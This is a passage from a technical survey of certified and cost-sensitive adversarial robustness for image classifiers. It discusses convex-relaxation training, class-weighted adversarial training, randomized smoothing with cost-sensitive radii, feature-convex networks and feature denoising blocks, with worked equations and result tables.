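minimise (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + α · Σⱼ (1/Nⱼ) Σ₍ᵢ : yᵢ = ⱼ₎ log( 1 + Σₖ C(j,k) · exp(−J(xᵢ, j, k)) )

N is the number of training images, j runs over the costly seed classes, Nⱼ is the number of images in class j, and k runs over that class's costly targets. Dividing by Nⱼ gives a rare seed class as much influence on the penalty as a common one.

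Because C · exp(−J) equals exp(−(J − ln C)), raising a cost in the matrix from 1 to 10 has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from J. For an image with a single costly target, this hardly matters while the proof is failing badly, since at J = −5 a small improvement in J reduces the penalty by almost the same amount under either cost. At J = 3, where the proof already holds, the same improvement reduces the penalty about seven times as much if the cost is 10. A higher cost therefore mainly makes training continue until the error is ruled out by a wider margin.

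When an image has several costly targets, the training effort on each is proportional to C · exp(−J). An error with a cost of 1 and J = −4 therefore gets about five times as much effort as an error with a cost of 10 and J = 0. Unlike in Elkan's decision rule, the unit of cost also matters. Multiplying every cost by 100 subtracts 4.6 from every J, and no change to α exactly undoes this.

The weight α sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and proved robustness. On MNIST, Zhang and Evans held out a fifth of the training images and tried values of α from 0.01 to 100 in factors of ten. Among the networks with a classification error below 4%, they chose the one with the lowest cost-sensitive robust error, then searched again around that α in factors of two. For CIFAR-10, the limit on classification error was 35%. The chosen α ranged from 10 for most single pairs of classes down to 0.04 for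 the MNIST matrices with 45 graded costs.

Without a cap on overall error, the search could select a network that always predicts the costly seed class. Such a cap does little to protect a rare class, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 have classes of roughly equal size.

### Results against training for overall robustness

Zhang and Evans compared their networks with a baseline of the same architecture trained on Wong and Kolter's loss, which treats all errors equally. The budgets were 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, both in the L-infinity norm. These are some of their results for matrices in which every costly error has a cost of 1:

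| Costly errors | Entries in the matrix | Robust error, baseline | Robust error, cost-sensitive | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 read as 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 90% |
| MNIST: any digit read as 1 | 9 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 94% |
| MNIST: 8 read as any digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% | 74% |
| MNIST: ten random pairs | 10 | 5.01% | 2.18% | 56% |
| MNIST: ten most vulnerable pairs | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% | 37% |
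| MNIST: even digits read as any digit | 45 | 13.13% | 9.44% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10: frog as bird | 1 | 19.90% | 1.20% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10: dog as anything | 9 | 57.20% | 28.90% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10: animals as vehicles | 24 | 16.67% | 7.42% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10: vehicles as animals | 24 | 12.07% | 8.00% | 34% |

In the first row, the number of 4s without a proof fell from 99 to 10, out of 982. Clean error stayed close to the baseline's 3.39% on MNIST and fell below the baseline's 31.80% in every CIFAR-10 task. Training with graded costs also reduced the robust cost, from 2.245 to 0.947, using the cheque forger's matrix with the cost of reading a digit as a smaller one set to zero.

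Zhang and Evans expected the largest gains from sparse matrices, because training for overall robustness uses much of a network's limited capacity on harmless errors. The fewer errors the matrix includes, the more of that capacity training can redirect. The results mostly fit this expectation, but the number of entries explains only part of the variation, since three of the MNIST matrices with nine or ten entries had reductions of 94%, 74% and 37%.

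The arrangement of the entries probably matters too. The network can reduce costly errors that all have the target 1 by predicting 1 less often, or ones that all have the seed 8 by predicting 8 more often. Scattered pairs don't allow such a simple shift. For example, if reading a 4 as a 9 and reading a 9 as a 4 are both costly, moving the boundary between them trades one error for the other.

This also suggests that the improvement in the first row makes other errors easier to cause. The network can protect its 4s by calling doubtful images 4, which makes it easier to turn a 9 into a 4. That error has a zero in the matrix, so only the ordinary loss on clean images discourages it, and training with that loss alone gave no provable protection on MNIST. Zhang and Evans's tables do not report robust error for the pairs set to zero in each matrix, so a designer should assume that those pairs are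 unprotected.

One remedy is to enter a small cost instead of zero. Another is to add a separate penalty for images from the other classes, as *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* does in its training loss.

The cost matrix may not account for all of the improvement either, because Zhang and Evans also tuned α for each task and kept a separate loss on clean images, and the baseline had neither. A matched baseline would use their objective with equal costs for all errors and its own tuned α.

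### Class-weighted adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't compute a bound, but it does produce attacked images, and the trainer can weight the loss on them by class:

min over θ of Σₖ wₖ · Rₖ(θ)

Here Rₖ is the average loss on attacked images of class k, and the weights wₖ add up to one. The attack is usually PGD, so a low Rₖ does not prove that the network is robust on class k.

Most researchers who use such weights want to close the gaps in robustness between classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly classified 71.9% of attacked ship images but only 21.2% of attacked cat images, although CIFAR-10 contains equal numbers of both. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 22 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76%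 of the CIFAR-10 networks, and networks with higher overall robustness tended to have larger gaps between classes.

The simplest methods raise a class's weight when its robust accuracy is low. *Worst-class* training goes further and minimises the largest Rₖ, which in effect puts all the weight on whichever class is doing worst. Zhi and colleagues' method, CODAT, is a compromise. It considers all weightings within a distance η of equal weights, measured by the chi-squared divergence, and trains against the worst of them. For K classes that weighting has a simple formula:

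wₖ = (1/K) · ( 1 + √η · (Rₖ − R̄)/s )

R̄ is the mean of the class losses and s is their standard deviation. Substituting these weights into the objective gives R̄ + √η · s, so training minimises the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation. With ten classes and η = 0.3, the value Zhi and colleagues used for ResNet-18, a class whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gets a weight of 0.155 instead of 0.1.

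This formula can produce negative weights. For a larger network, Zhi and colleagues used η = 0.8, which gives a negative weight to any class more than 1.12 standard deviations below the mean. Training then favours a higher loss on that class. They found that large values of η lowered both average and worst-class accuracy and could make training fail. They attribute this to an overly conservative model, but negative weights could also be a cause.

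The tests used three attacks at a budget of 8/255: PGD with 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack with 30 steps, and AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. Some of the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are below. They include TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust loss, and two worst-class methods, CFOL and WAT.

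| Training | Average, AutoAttack | Worst class, AutoAttack | Worst class, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.0% | 18.8% | 22.0% |
| TRADES | 49.5% | 24.5% | 28.5% |
| CFOL | 43.0% | 22.1% | 32.3% |
| WAT | 46.8% | 30.9% | 36.3% |
| CODAT | 46.6% | 32.3% | 37.3% |

CODAT raised worst-class accuracy by 13.5 points over adversarial training and lowered average accuracy by less than half a point. The choice of attack affects how large such gains appear. CFOL improved worst-class accuracy by 10.3 points under PGD but only 3.3 under AutoAttack.

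The gains are much smaller with many classes. On CIFAR-100, CODAT raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 1% to 2%. Each class has only 100 test images, so this is one more image classified correctly. For this reason, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports accuracy on the worst 10% of CIFAR-100 classes.

A more basic problem is that robust accuracy on the training images can be a poor guide to which class needs help. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the worst class in training may not be the worst in testing, and that two reweighting methods increased the mismatch. Their method instead builds a table of how often attacked images of each class are misclassified as each other class, and penalises the table's spectral norm (its largest singular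 value), which limits the worst-class error.

Two epochs of this training raised a large TRADES network's worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 23.2% to 36.3%, and its average accuracy from 52.5% to 53.5%. The best reweighting method in the same comparison reached 35.4% in the worst class, which is only about nine fewer test images classified correctly.

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, changed the labels rather than the class weights, adding entries that record how the trainer altered each image. On ImageNet, this cut the average error under 40-step PGD from 70.3% to 32.7%, but the standard deviation between classes fell only from 15.8 to 15.3 points. Error under attack was only six points higher than on clean images. This would be remarkable if it held up, but PGD was the only adversarial attack they used, and PGD can't rule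 out gradient masking.

### Equal protection and protection by harm

The network that protects classes most equally may not be the one that minimises harm. Suppose one network correctly classifies 60% of attacked melanoma images and 30% of attacked keratosis images, and another correctly classifies 45% of each. Worst-class training would favour the second network because its lowest class accuracy is higher. But if every error on a melanoma costs 10 and every error on a keratosis costs 1, the expected cost for one image of each is 4.70 with the first network and 6.05 with the second, an increase of more than a quarter.

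Equal protection is a sensible aim when errors on all classes do similar harm, or when nobody can say which do more. It also makes some sense when the attacker can choose the seed class, since Zhi and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker will look for the weakest one. But such an attacker would presumably also consider how much they gain from a successful attack on each class. A defender who knows the costs could multiply each Rₖ by the harm of an error on that class before taking the maximum.

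Class weights also cannot distinguish a dangerous target class from a harmless one. They give one number to each seed class, so they can represent a cost matrix only if its costs depend on the true class alone. The usual training attack is untargeted too. If melanomas were most easily mistaken for some other malignant class, a large weight on melanoma could still direct most of the training at an error that does little harm. Targeted attacks on the costly classes would fit the matrix better. *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* puts a cost matrix into adversarial training to protect one chosen class, though without a proof.

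### Proof on small networks, or scale without proof

Zhang and Evans's MNIST network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. For CIFAR-10 they used four convolutional layers and had to approximate the bound with random projections during training. The computation needed for the exact bound can grow with the square of the network's size. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* describes the method as infeasible for its skin-lesion images and for Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

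Certified training has improved since then, partly by using looser bounds. Interval bound propagation tracks only the lowest and highest values of each unit from layer to layer. In the example with two identical units, it would give J = −2.5, far worse than the −0.25 from the triangles. Yet *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that networks trained with it consistently reach better certified accuracy than those trained with tighter relaxations. One explanation is that tighter relaxations make the loss harder to optimise. The best recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training, then check the finished network with a slower, more exact verifier.

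Melis and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network both ways on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The zeros are estimates, based on the verifier proving none of the first ten images robust within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Getting a proof means giving up about nine points of clean accuracy and four points of accuracy under attack at the smaller budget, and twenty points of clean accuracy at the larger one. Adversarial training can also use much larger networks. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned one that had been trained on a million generated images, and it reached 88.7% clean accuracy and 62.7% under AutoAttack at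 8/255, with 39.3% in the worst class.

These certified results all treat errors equally. Zhang and Evans's penalty works however J is obtained, so a designer could compute J with interval bounds and probably get a better network than theirs. This makes the most sense when the list of costly errors is short, the budget is small and a small network can classify the images well.

A proof is also useful after deployment, when the true class is unknown, because Wong and Kolter show that the bound can be computed for the predicted class instead. If the network labels an image as a mole and the bound rules out "melanoma" everywhere within ε, no attack within ε could have produced that image from a melanoma image that the network would have recognised. A clinic could send the images that fail this check to a doctor, though some of them would be harmless.

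## Certifying protection against costly errors with random noise

Convex relaxation follows a perturbation through every layer of a network, which becomes impractical when the network is large. *Randomized smoothing* instead treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes a majority vote. The more lopsided the vote, the more an attacker has to alter the image to change the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee of this kind and used it to certify classifiers on full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other certified defence could do at the time.

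### How a vote gives a guarantee

Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often when every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + noise) = c ), where noise ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose f assigns a share p_A of the noisy copies to class A and a share p_B to the runner-up, class B. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the shares cannot change much.

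To find the most they can change, Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that would lose the most votes for A. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, with A on the near side and everything else on the far side. Along the direction of the attack the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional normal distribution, so A's share after the attack is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. By the same argument, B's share is at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ ). A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ, and solving for r gives the certified radius in the L2 norm:

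R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The formula assumes nothing about f, so it works for a network of any size. It is also tight, because for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer. Certifying a larger radius would therefore require knowing more about the network than its vote shares.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same shares, but it also hides more of the image. With σ = 0.25, an ImageNet classifier had 67% accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

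### Replacing the runner-up with the costly class

The radius R protects against every change of answer, including harmless ones. Xin, Chen and colleagues, in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the runner-up in the formula with the likeliest costly class:

R_cost = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(highest share of any costly class) )

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of a melanoma image split 60% for melanoma, 30% for another malignant class and 5% for mole, with the rest scattered. Only "mole" is costly. The ordinary radius is 0.25 × (0.253 + 0.524) = 0.19, while the cost-sensitive radius is 0.25 × (0.253 + 1.645) = 0.47. The limits on each share show what happens in between:

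| Distance moved | Melanoma, at least | Harmless runner-up, at most | Mole, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.19 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 0.47 | 24% | 66% | 24% |

An attacker who moves the image by more than 0.19 may be able to change the answer to the other malignant class, but changing it to "mole" requires moving the image by at least 0.47.

Even this is slightly pessimistic, because "mole" has to beat the harmless runner-up as well as melanoma. Melanoma and the runner-up start with 90% of the votes between them. By the same bound, applied to their combined share, "mole" cannot overtake both until the image has moved by about 0.54.

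If every wrong class is costly, the cost-sensitive radius is the same as the ordinary one. The benefit therefore comes from zeros in the cost matrix, and it is largest when the most likely mistake is harmless. Xin and colleagues also define a separate radius for each costly target, which they use to calculate robust cost. All these radii are zero if the smoothed classifier misclassifies the original image, even if that mistake is harmless.

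### Estimating the radius from samples

Nobody can calculate a neural network's exact vote shares, so the certification algorithm estimates them. It first classifies a small batch of noisy copies to pick the top class. It then classifies a larger, fresh batch and counts the votes for each class.

The radius has to hold despite sampling error, with a failure probability of at most some small α. The algorithm therefore uses a lower confidence bound on the top class's share, with failure probability α/2, and an upper confidence bound on the share of each costly class. The likeliest costly class in the sample may not be the likeliest in truth, so the upper bounds all have to hold at once. With m costly classes, each bound gets a failure probability of α/(2m). By the union bound, the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their separate chances:

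α/2 + m · α/(2m) = α

The algorithm also computes the radius that Cohen and colleagues use in practice, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). This formula assumes that all votes not cast for the top class go to a single rival, so it needs only one confidence bound, at the full α. The algorithm returns the larger of the two radii, or abstains if neither is positive.

In the melanoma example, suppose 10,000 noisy copies split exactly 60/30/5 and α is 0.001. The cost-sensitive estimate is about 0.45, close to the true 0.47, while the single-rival estimate is only 0.11. The single-rival estimate is better when nearly all the remaining votes go to one costly class. For CIFAR-10 cats and a network trained with Gaussian noise, Xin and colleagues found this in 0.9% of cases with one costly target and 22.1% with nine.

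Their proof covers each radius separately, but not the larger of the two, which is wrong if either is wrong. The two estimates mostly fail together when the top class's share is too high, so the failure probability is at most 1.5α rather than 2α. Running the algorithm with two-thirds of the intended α would fix this and barely change the radii.

### Training for larger radii

The simplest way to protect a costly seed class is to give its images more weight in training. Zhang and Evans tried this with ordinary training, but provable robustness did not improve and the network's robust cost stayed at its maximum. The ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs for unaltered images, so giving some of those images more weight does not necessarily make the network more robust to small changes in them.

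Training for smoothing adds the same kind of noise that the certificate later uses. The loss on cats falls when the network recognises more noisy cats, and the share it recognises is p_A. A larger weight on cats therefore tends to increase their certified radius directly. On CIFAR-10, reweighting the loss for a network trained with Gaussian noise raised the share of cats with a radius above 0.5 from 22.3% to 50.6%.

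The best weight was nearly always 1.1. As written, the objective averages the loss on cats separately from the loss on everything else. Cats are only a tenth of the images, so each cat would get about ten times the weight of any other image, which could explain why such a small weight has such a large effect.

Because class weights ignore the target, Xin and colleagues add a *margin loss*, which acts on the radius for each costly target k:

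loss on noisy images + λ₁ · [ average of M(r, γ₁) over other images + λ₂ · average of Σₖ C(y,k) · M(rₖ, γ₂) over costly seed images ]

where M(r, γ) is γ − r if r is between 0 and γ, and zero otherwise. The number of votes changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Training uses the network's average softmax probabilities over the noisy copies instead.

The cap γ is 16 for costly seed images and 4 for other images, so training keeps enlarging the radii of costly seed images after it has stopped enlarging the others. A misclassified image has a negative radius and contributes nothing to M, so only the ordinary loss can correct it. A target with a cost of 10 always gets ten times as much weight in training as a target with a cost of 1, unlike in Zhang and Evans's objective.

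### Where the gains on CIFAR-10 come from

Xin and colleagues trained 56-layer networks with σ = 0.5 and counted the share of costly seed images with a correct answer and a certified radius above 0.5. One of their baselines was SmoothAdv, an existing method that finds perturbations which fool the smoothed classifier and trains on noisy copies of the results. These are the figures with cats as the costly seed class:

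| Costly errors | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv, reweighted | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat as anything else | 27.1% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Cat as bird, deer or dog | 38.7% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| Cat as dog | 57.1% | 80.4% | 92.4% |

Overall accuracy was between 66% and 68% throughout. SmoothAdv does not use the cost matrix, so its training did not change, and the rise in its figures from 27.1% to 57.1% comes entirely from certifying against one error instead of nine.

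Reweighting then adds between 23 and 37 points. The margin loss adds another 1.3 points when every error on a cat is costly, 5.1 when only three targets are costly, and 12.0 when only one is. This fits the fact that class weights lose information only when errors on cats differ in cost.

The pattern did not hold on Imagenette, where the margin loss beat the best reweighted network by 7.8 points when all errors on the seed class were costly and by 3.6 points when only a single pair was. The single-pair case had less room for improvement because the reweighted network already reached 91.1%.

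The 1.3-point gain is too small to mean much. In the tuning experiments, the margin loss scored 58.3% with what appears to be the same setting, and accuracy was 1.4 points lower. The choice of weights matters far more. Raising both λ₁ and λ₂ from 3 to 4 increased certified robustness from 51% to 73% and lowered accuracy from 67% to 63%. Any comparison of two methods therefore depends heavily on how much loss of accuracy is accepted for each.

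Protecting cats also increases errors on other classes. Xin and colleagues compared their network with one trained by MACER, a method that enlarges certified radii without regard to cost. On unaltered images, the error rate for cats fell from 40.1% to 11.1%, but the share of dogs classified as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. Other errors on dogs became rarer, so the total error rate for dogs rose less, from 31.0% to 53.5%. The network had learned to classify images as cats more readily, which is acceptable only if mistaking a dog for a cat is really as harmless as its zero in the cost matrix implies.

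Smoothing gives clearly higher clean accuracy than the earlier proofs. At an L2 budget of 0.25, with mistaking a cat for a dog as the only costly error, smoothing with the margin loss reached 93.5% certified robustness and 80.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% and 61.2% for Zhang and Evans's method. Smoothing also ran on full ImageNet. With "street sign" as the costly seed class, certified robustness was 84% with the margin loss and 78% with the best reweighted network, but each class has only 50 validation images, so the gap is about three images.

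### Skin lesions

The most realistic test used HAM10k, a set of 10,015 skin lesion images. The task was to separate malignant from benign lesions, with a cost of 10 for a missed malignancy and 1 for a false alarm. The best reweighted baseline had a certified robustness of 21.7% on malignant lesions, and the margin loss raised this to 34.4%.

Most of the gain came from recognising more malignant lesions. A misclassified image has a radius of zero, so certified robustness cannot exceed *recall*, the share of malignant lesions that the network recognises. Recall rose from 23.5% to 41.3%. The reweighted network could certify about 92% of the malignant lesions it recognised, and the margin-loss network about 83%.

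A recall of 41.3% means that the network misses 59% of malignant lesions even without an attack. Its accuracy is still 83.2% because most of the test lesions were benign. The recall, the accuracy and the precision of 52.0% (the share of its malignant diagnoses that are correct) together imply that about 17% of the test lesions were malignant, so a program that called every lesion benign would be about 83% accurate.

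Under the experiment's cost matrix, a program that called every lesion malignant would have an average cost of about 0.83 per image, and no attack could raise it because the program ignores the image. The margin-loss network does worse, with an average cost of about 1.08 on unaltered images and a reported robust cost of 1.17.

One likely reason is the majority vote, which sets the threshold at one half when the 10:1 cost ratio calls for something closer to 1/11. A designer could lower the threshold without losing the guarantee. If the classifier reports "malignant" whenever that class gets more than a share t of the votes, the certified radius of a malignant answer becomes

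σ · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t) )

where p is the malignant share. With σ = 0.5 and t = 1/11, this adds 0.67 to the radius of every malignant answer and takes the same amount from every benign one. Vote shares are not calibrated probabilities, so the designer would need to choose t on held-out images, but this seems an obvious thing to try before designing a new loss.

### The price in computation and the limits of L2

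Smoothing needs many runs of the network for each image. Pfrommer and colleagues measured about 5.8 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 112 seconds for a larger image made from the bytes of a malware file. The number of runs also limits the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the algorithm can certify a radius of at most 1.23 with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 1.91.

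Researchers have found ways to reduce this computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace sampling in the space of images with calculations in a much smaller space of probabilities, and report a nearly tenfold reduction in computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, tune a quicker test to stand in for the full certificate, without training a new network. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, full smoothing took 2,000 runs per image and certified 70.1% of images. The quicker test took 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label, and approved 56.1%.

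The faster test gives a weaker guarantee, which matters when errors have unequal costs. It limits false approvals to an average of 5% over all inputs. If 3% of inputs belong to the costly class, the test could wrongly approve every one of them after an attack and still meet the limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the risk can exceed the limit in rare classes. They also describe a safer version that runs the full certificate on any image the faster test rejects, but this version still accepts the faster test's false approvals.

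A more basic limitation is that the guarantee is measured in the L2 norm. Changing each of d pixel values by the same amount gives an L2 distance √d times that amount, so an L2 radius guarantees an L-infinity radius only 1/√d as large. For CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against L-infinity changes of up to about 2.3/255. The skin-lesion images had 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so the same L2 radius covers only about 0.25/255, a quarter of one brightness level.

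Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so a designer can partly compensate by raising σ. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) give different pixels different amounts of noise. This stretches the certified region in the directions with more noise, though the guaranteed L2 radius still depends on the pixel with the least noise. Neither change addresses an attacker who rotates the image or edits its medical content.

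### A one-sided certificate without sampling

When there are two classes and only one direction of error matters, a different architecture can give a certificate from a single forward and backward pass. Pfrommer and colleagues call it a *feature-convex network*. It computes a score g(φ(x)) and predicts the sensitive class, say "malignant", when the score is positive. The feature map φ is simple and can increase distances by at most a known factor L. The rest of the network, g, is convex because it uses ReLUs and allows only non-negative weights between hidden layers.

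A convex function never falls below its tangent plane. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the features move by at most L · ‖δ‖, so the score can fall by at most L · ‖δ‖ times the size of the gradient of g at the original features. The prediction must therefore stay "malignant" while

‖δ‖ < g(φ(x)) / ( L · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖* )

The star means that the gradient is measured in the dual norm, which is L2 for an L2 attack, L1 for an L-infinity attack and L-infinity for an L1 attack. For example, a score of 2, a gradient with an L2 norm of 4 and L = √2 give a certified L2 radius of 0.35.

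The tangent plane limits how far the score can fall but not how far it can rise, so it gives no certificate for "benign" predictions. This suits a defender who only worries about hidden malignancies. Adding a positive constant to the score also works as a cost-sensitive threshold. The network then predicts "malignant" more often, and every malignant prediction has a larger certified radius.

Certification was deterministic and took about 0.002 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, roughly 3,000 times faster than smoothing. The radii matched or exceeded those of all the other methods in the L1 norm, and were comparable but not the best in L2 and L-infinity. The L1 results were strongest on malware, where a radius of r covers arbitrary changes to up to r bytes. Even there, Pfrommer and colleagues expect little immediate practical benefit, because an attacker can change many bytes by reordering unrelated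 instructions, without affecting what the program does.

Low accuracy may be the main obstacle. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that a convex network without a feature map can perfectly separate CIFAR-10's training images of cats and dogs, but the one they trained reached only 73.4% accuracy on those images. They used a feature map to improve on this. They did not test the method on medical images, and their extension to more than two classes is only a proof of concept. Smoothing is more developed for cost matrices with several costly pairs.

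### Certificates and the security of a deployed system

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer is stable around the image it receives, but the answer may still be wrong, and someone may already have altered the image. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. An attacker who ignores the certified budget could push a melanoma image far enough into the benign region that the altered image receives a large certificate. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to search for adversarial examples, so Cullen and colleagues recommend disclosing certificates only to trusted users.

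They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other safeguards. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think certificates are still likely to produce "security theatre". This concern depends on how organisations behave, and its main support is an analogy with privacy guarantees. The technical objection is much stronger because it follows directly from what a certificate proves.

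The true class of an image determines which targets are costly, and it is known for a test set but not in deployment. When a deployed system answers "mole", the clinic can use the same check as with Wong and Kolter's bound, because the smoothing formula also gives a distance within which the classifier never answers "melanoma".

That check covers only melanomas that the classifier would have recognised without an attack. The skin-lesion network misses 59% of malignant lesions even when there is no attack, and a certificate on a benign prediction does not help identify them.

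## How a feature denoising block works

Xie and colleagues (CVPR 2019) added blocks between a network's layers to filter out the noise they had seen in the feature maps of attacked images. Cost-weighted training and randomized smoothing, by contrast, leave the network's architecture unchanged.

### The feature-noise hypothesis

The feature maps for the digital clock and similar examples come from the middle of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs and attacked with ε = 16. The hypothesis is that the spurious values eventually outweigh those produced by the object, which changes the prediction. This assumes that a strong value means the network has detected something at that location. Researchers often make this assumption, but it cannot be proved from the feature maps.

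This noise is hard to quantify mainly because different networks are hard to compare. Xie and colleagues found that adding a block and retraining tends to change the size and spread of all the features, so a value of 3 in one network may be equivalent to 30 in another.

Measuring the noise within a single network is easier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, divided the change in a layer's features by their original size:

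Eₗ = ‖fₗ(x′) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖

Here fₗ(x) is the features of the clean image at layer l, and x′ is the altered image. On 30 attacked images, the relative change in the features grew from layer to layer, and near the output it was much larger than the change from random noise.

A later measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two sets of features by how each arranges the same images relative to one another. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) notes that multiplying all the features by a constant does not change CKA. This removes part of the obstacle. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) used CKA and found that clean and attacked images have very different features in normally trained networks, but similar ones in adversarially trained networks.

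This supports the original observation but somewhat weakens the case for a filter, because adversarial training seems to remove much of the noise by itself. The clock pictures come from a network without that training, while the blocks go into networks that have it. Xie and colleagues also show feature maps from an adversarially trained network, just before and after the filter. Some noise is visible before the filter and much less after it, but these are again pictures rather than measurements.

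### Filtering pixels and filtering features

A simpler idea is to clean the image before it enters the network. Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser to restore the original pixels and put it in front of an ImageNet classifier. At ε = 16, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, yet the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The small remaining error grew through the layers until the top features were almost as distorted as without the denoiser.

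They then trained the denoiser to restore the classifier's final scores instead of the pixels. Accuracy rose to 69.2%, even though the denoised images were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images were.

However, the attacks in these tests did not account for the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. This reduced accuracy to 0% with a perturbation budget of only 4/255.

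Xie's blocks held up better than Liao's denoiser, raising accuracy by about three points over the same network without them, even though the attack used gradients that passed through the blocks. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering features works where filtering pixels fails. But they trained their whole network together against fresh attacks, while Liao and colleagues trained only a denoiser, on a fixed set of attacked images, in front of a fixed classifier. This difference in training could explain the result just as well as the position of the filter.

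Recent work on pixel filters also suggests that training matters. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) put a bilateral filter in front of a CIFAR-10 network that had not been adversarially trained. Under an L-infinity attack of about 8/255, the filter alone raised accuracy only from 0.2% to 1.0%. Random noise alone gave 25.5%, and noise followed by the filter gave 36.5%. In an adversarially trained network, the combination raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.3% to 67.2%, although a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences reduced it to 62.4%.

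### The parts of the block

At each position i on the grid of a layer's feature maps, there is a list of numbers xᵢ, one for each *channel*, or learned pattern. The denoising block computes a filtered version yᵢ of this list and returns

xᵢ + W·yᵢ

The block first applies a filter, which replaces the features at each position with some kind of average over other positions. A *1×1 convolution* then multiplies the result at each position by the same matrix W. This can strengthen, weaken or mix channels, but it does not move information between positions. Finally, a *skip connection* adds the block's original input.

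Only the filter removes noise, but it can also blur details that the network needs. The skip connection therefore preserves the original features, and W controls how much of the filtered version to add. The network learns W during training along with its other weights.

Xie and colleagues adapted this design from *Non-local Neural Networks* (Wang, Girshick and colleagues, 2017), which used it to relate distant parts of a video. Wang and colleagues followed W with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, and started its scale at zero. The block therefore has no effect at first, and its influence grows only if that lowers the loss. Facebook's code for the denoising block, which Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) reuse in *Feature Space Attack*, also starts this scale at zero.

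The block's output has the same shape as its input, so a designer can insert the block almost anywhere in a network. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) group it with several later plug-in modules that alter features in other ways.

### The filters

The best results came from *non-local means*, a method from image processing that averages over the whole grid and gives more weight to positions with similar features:

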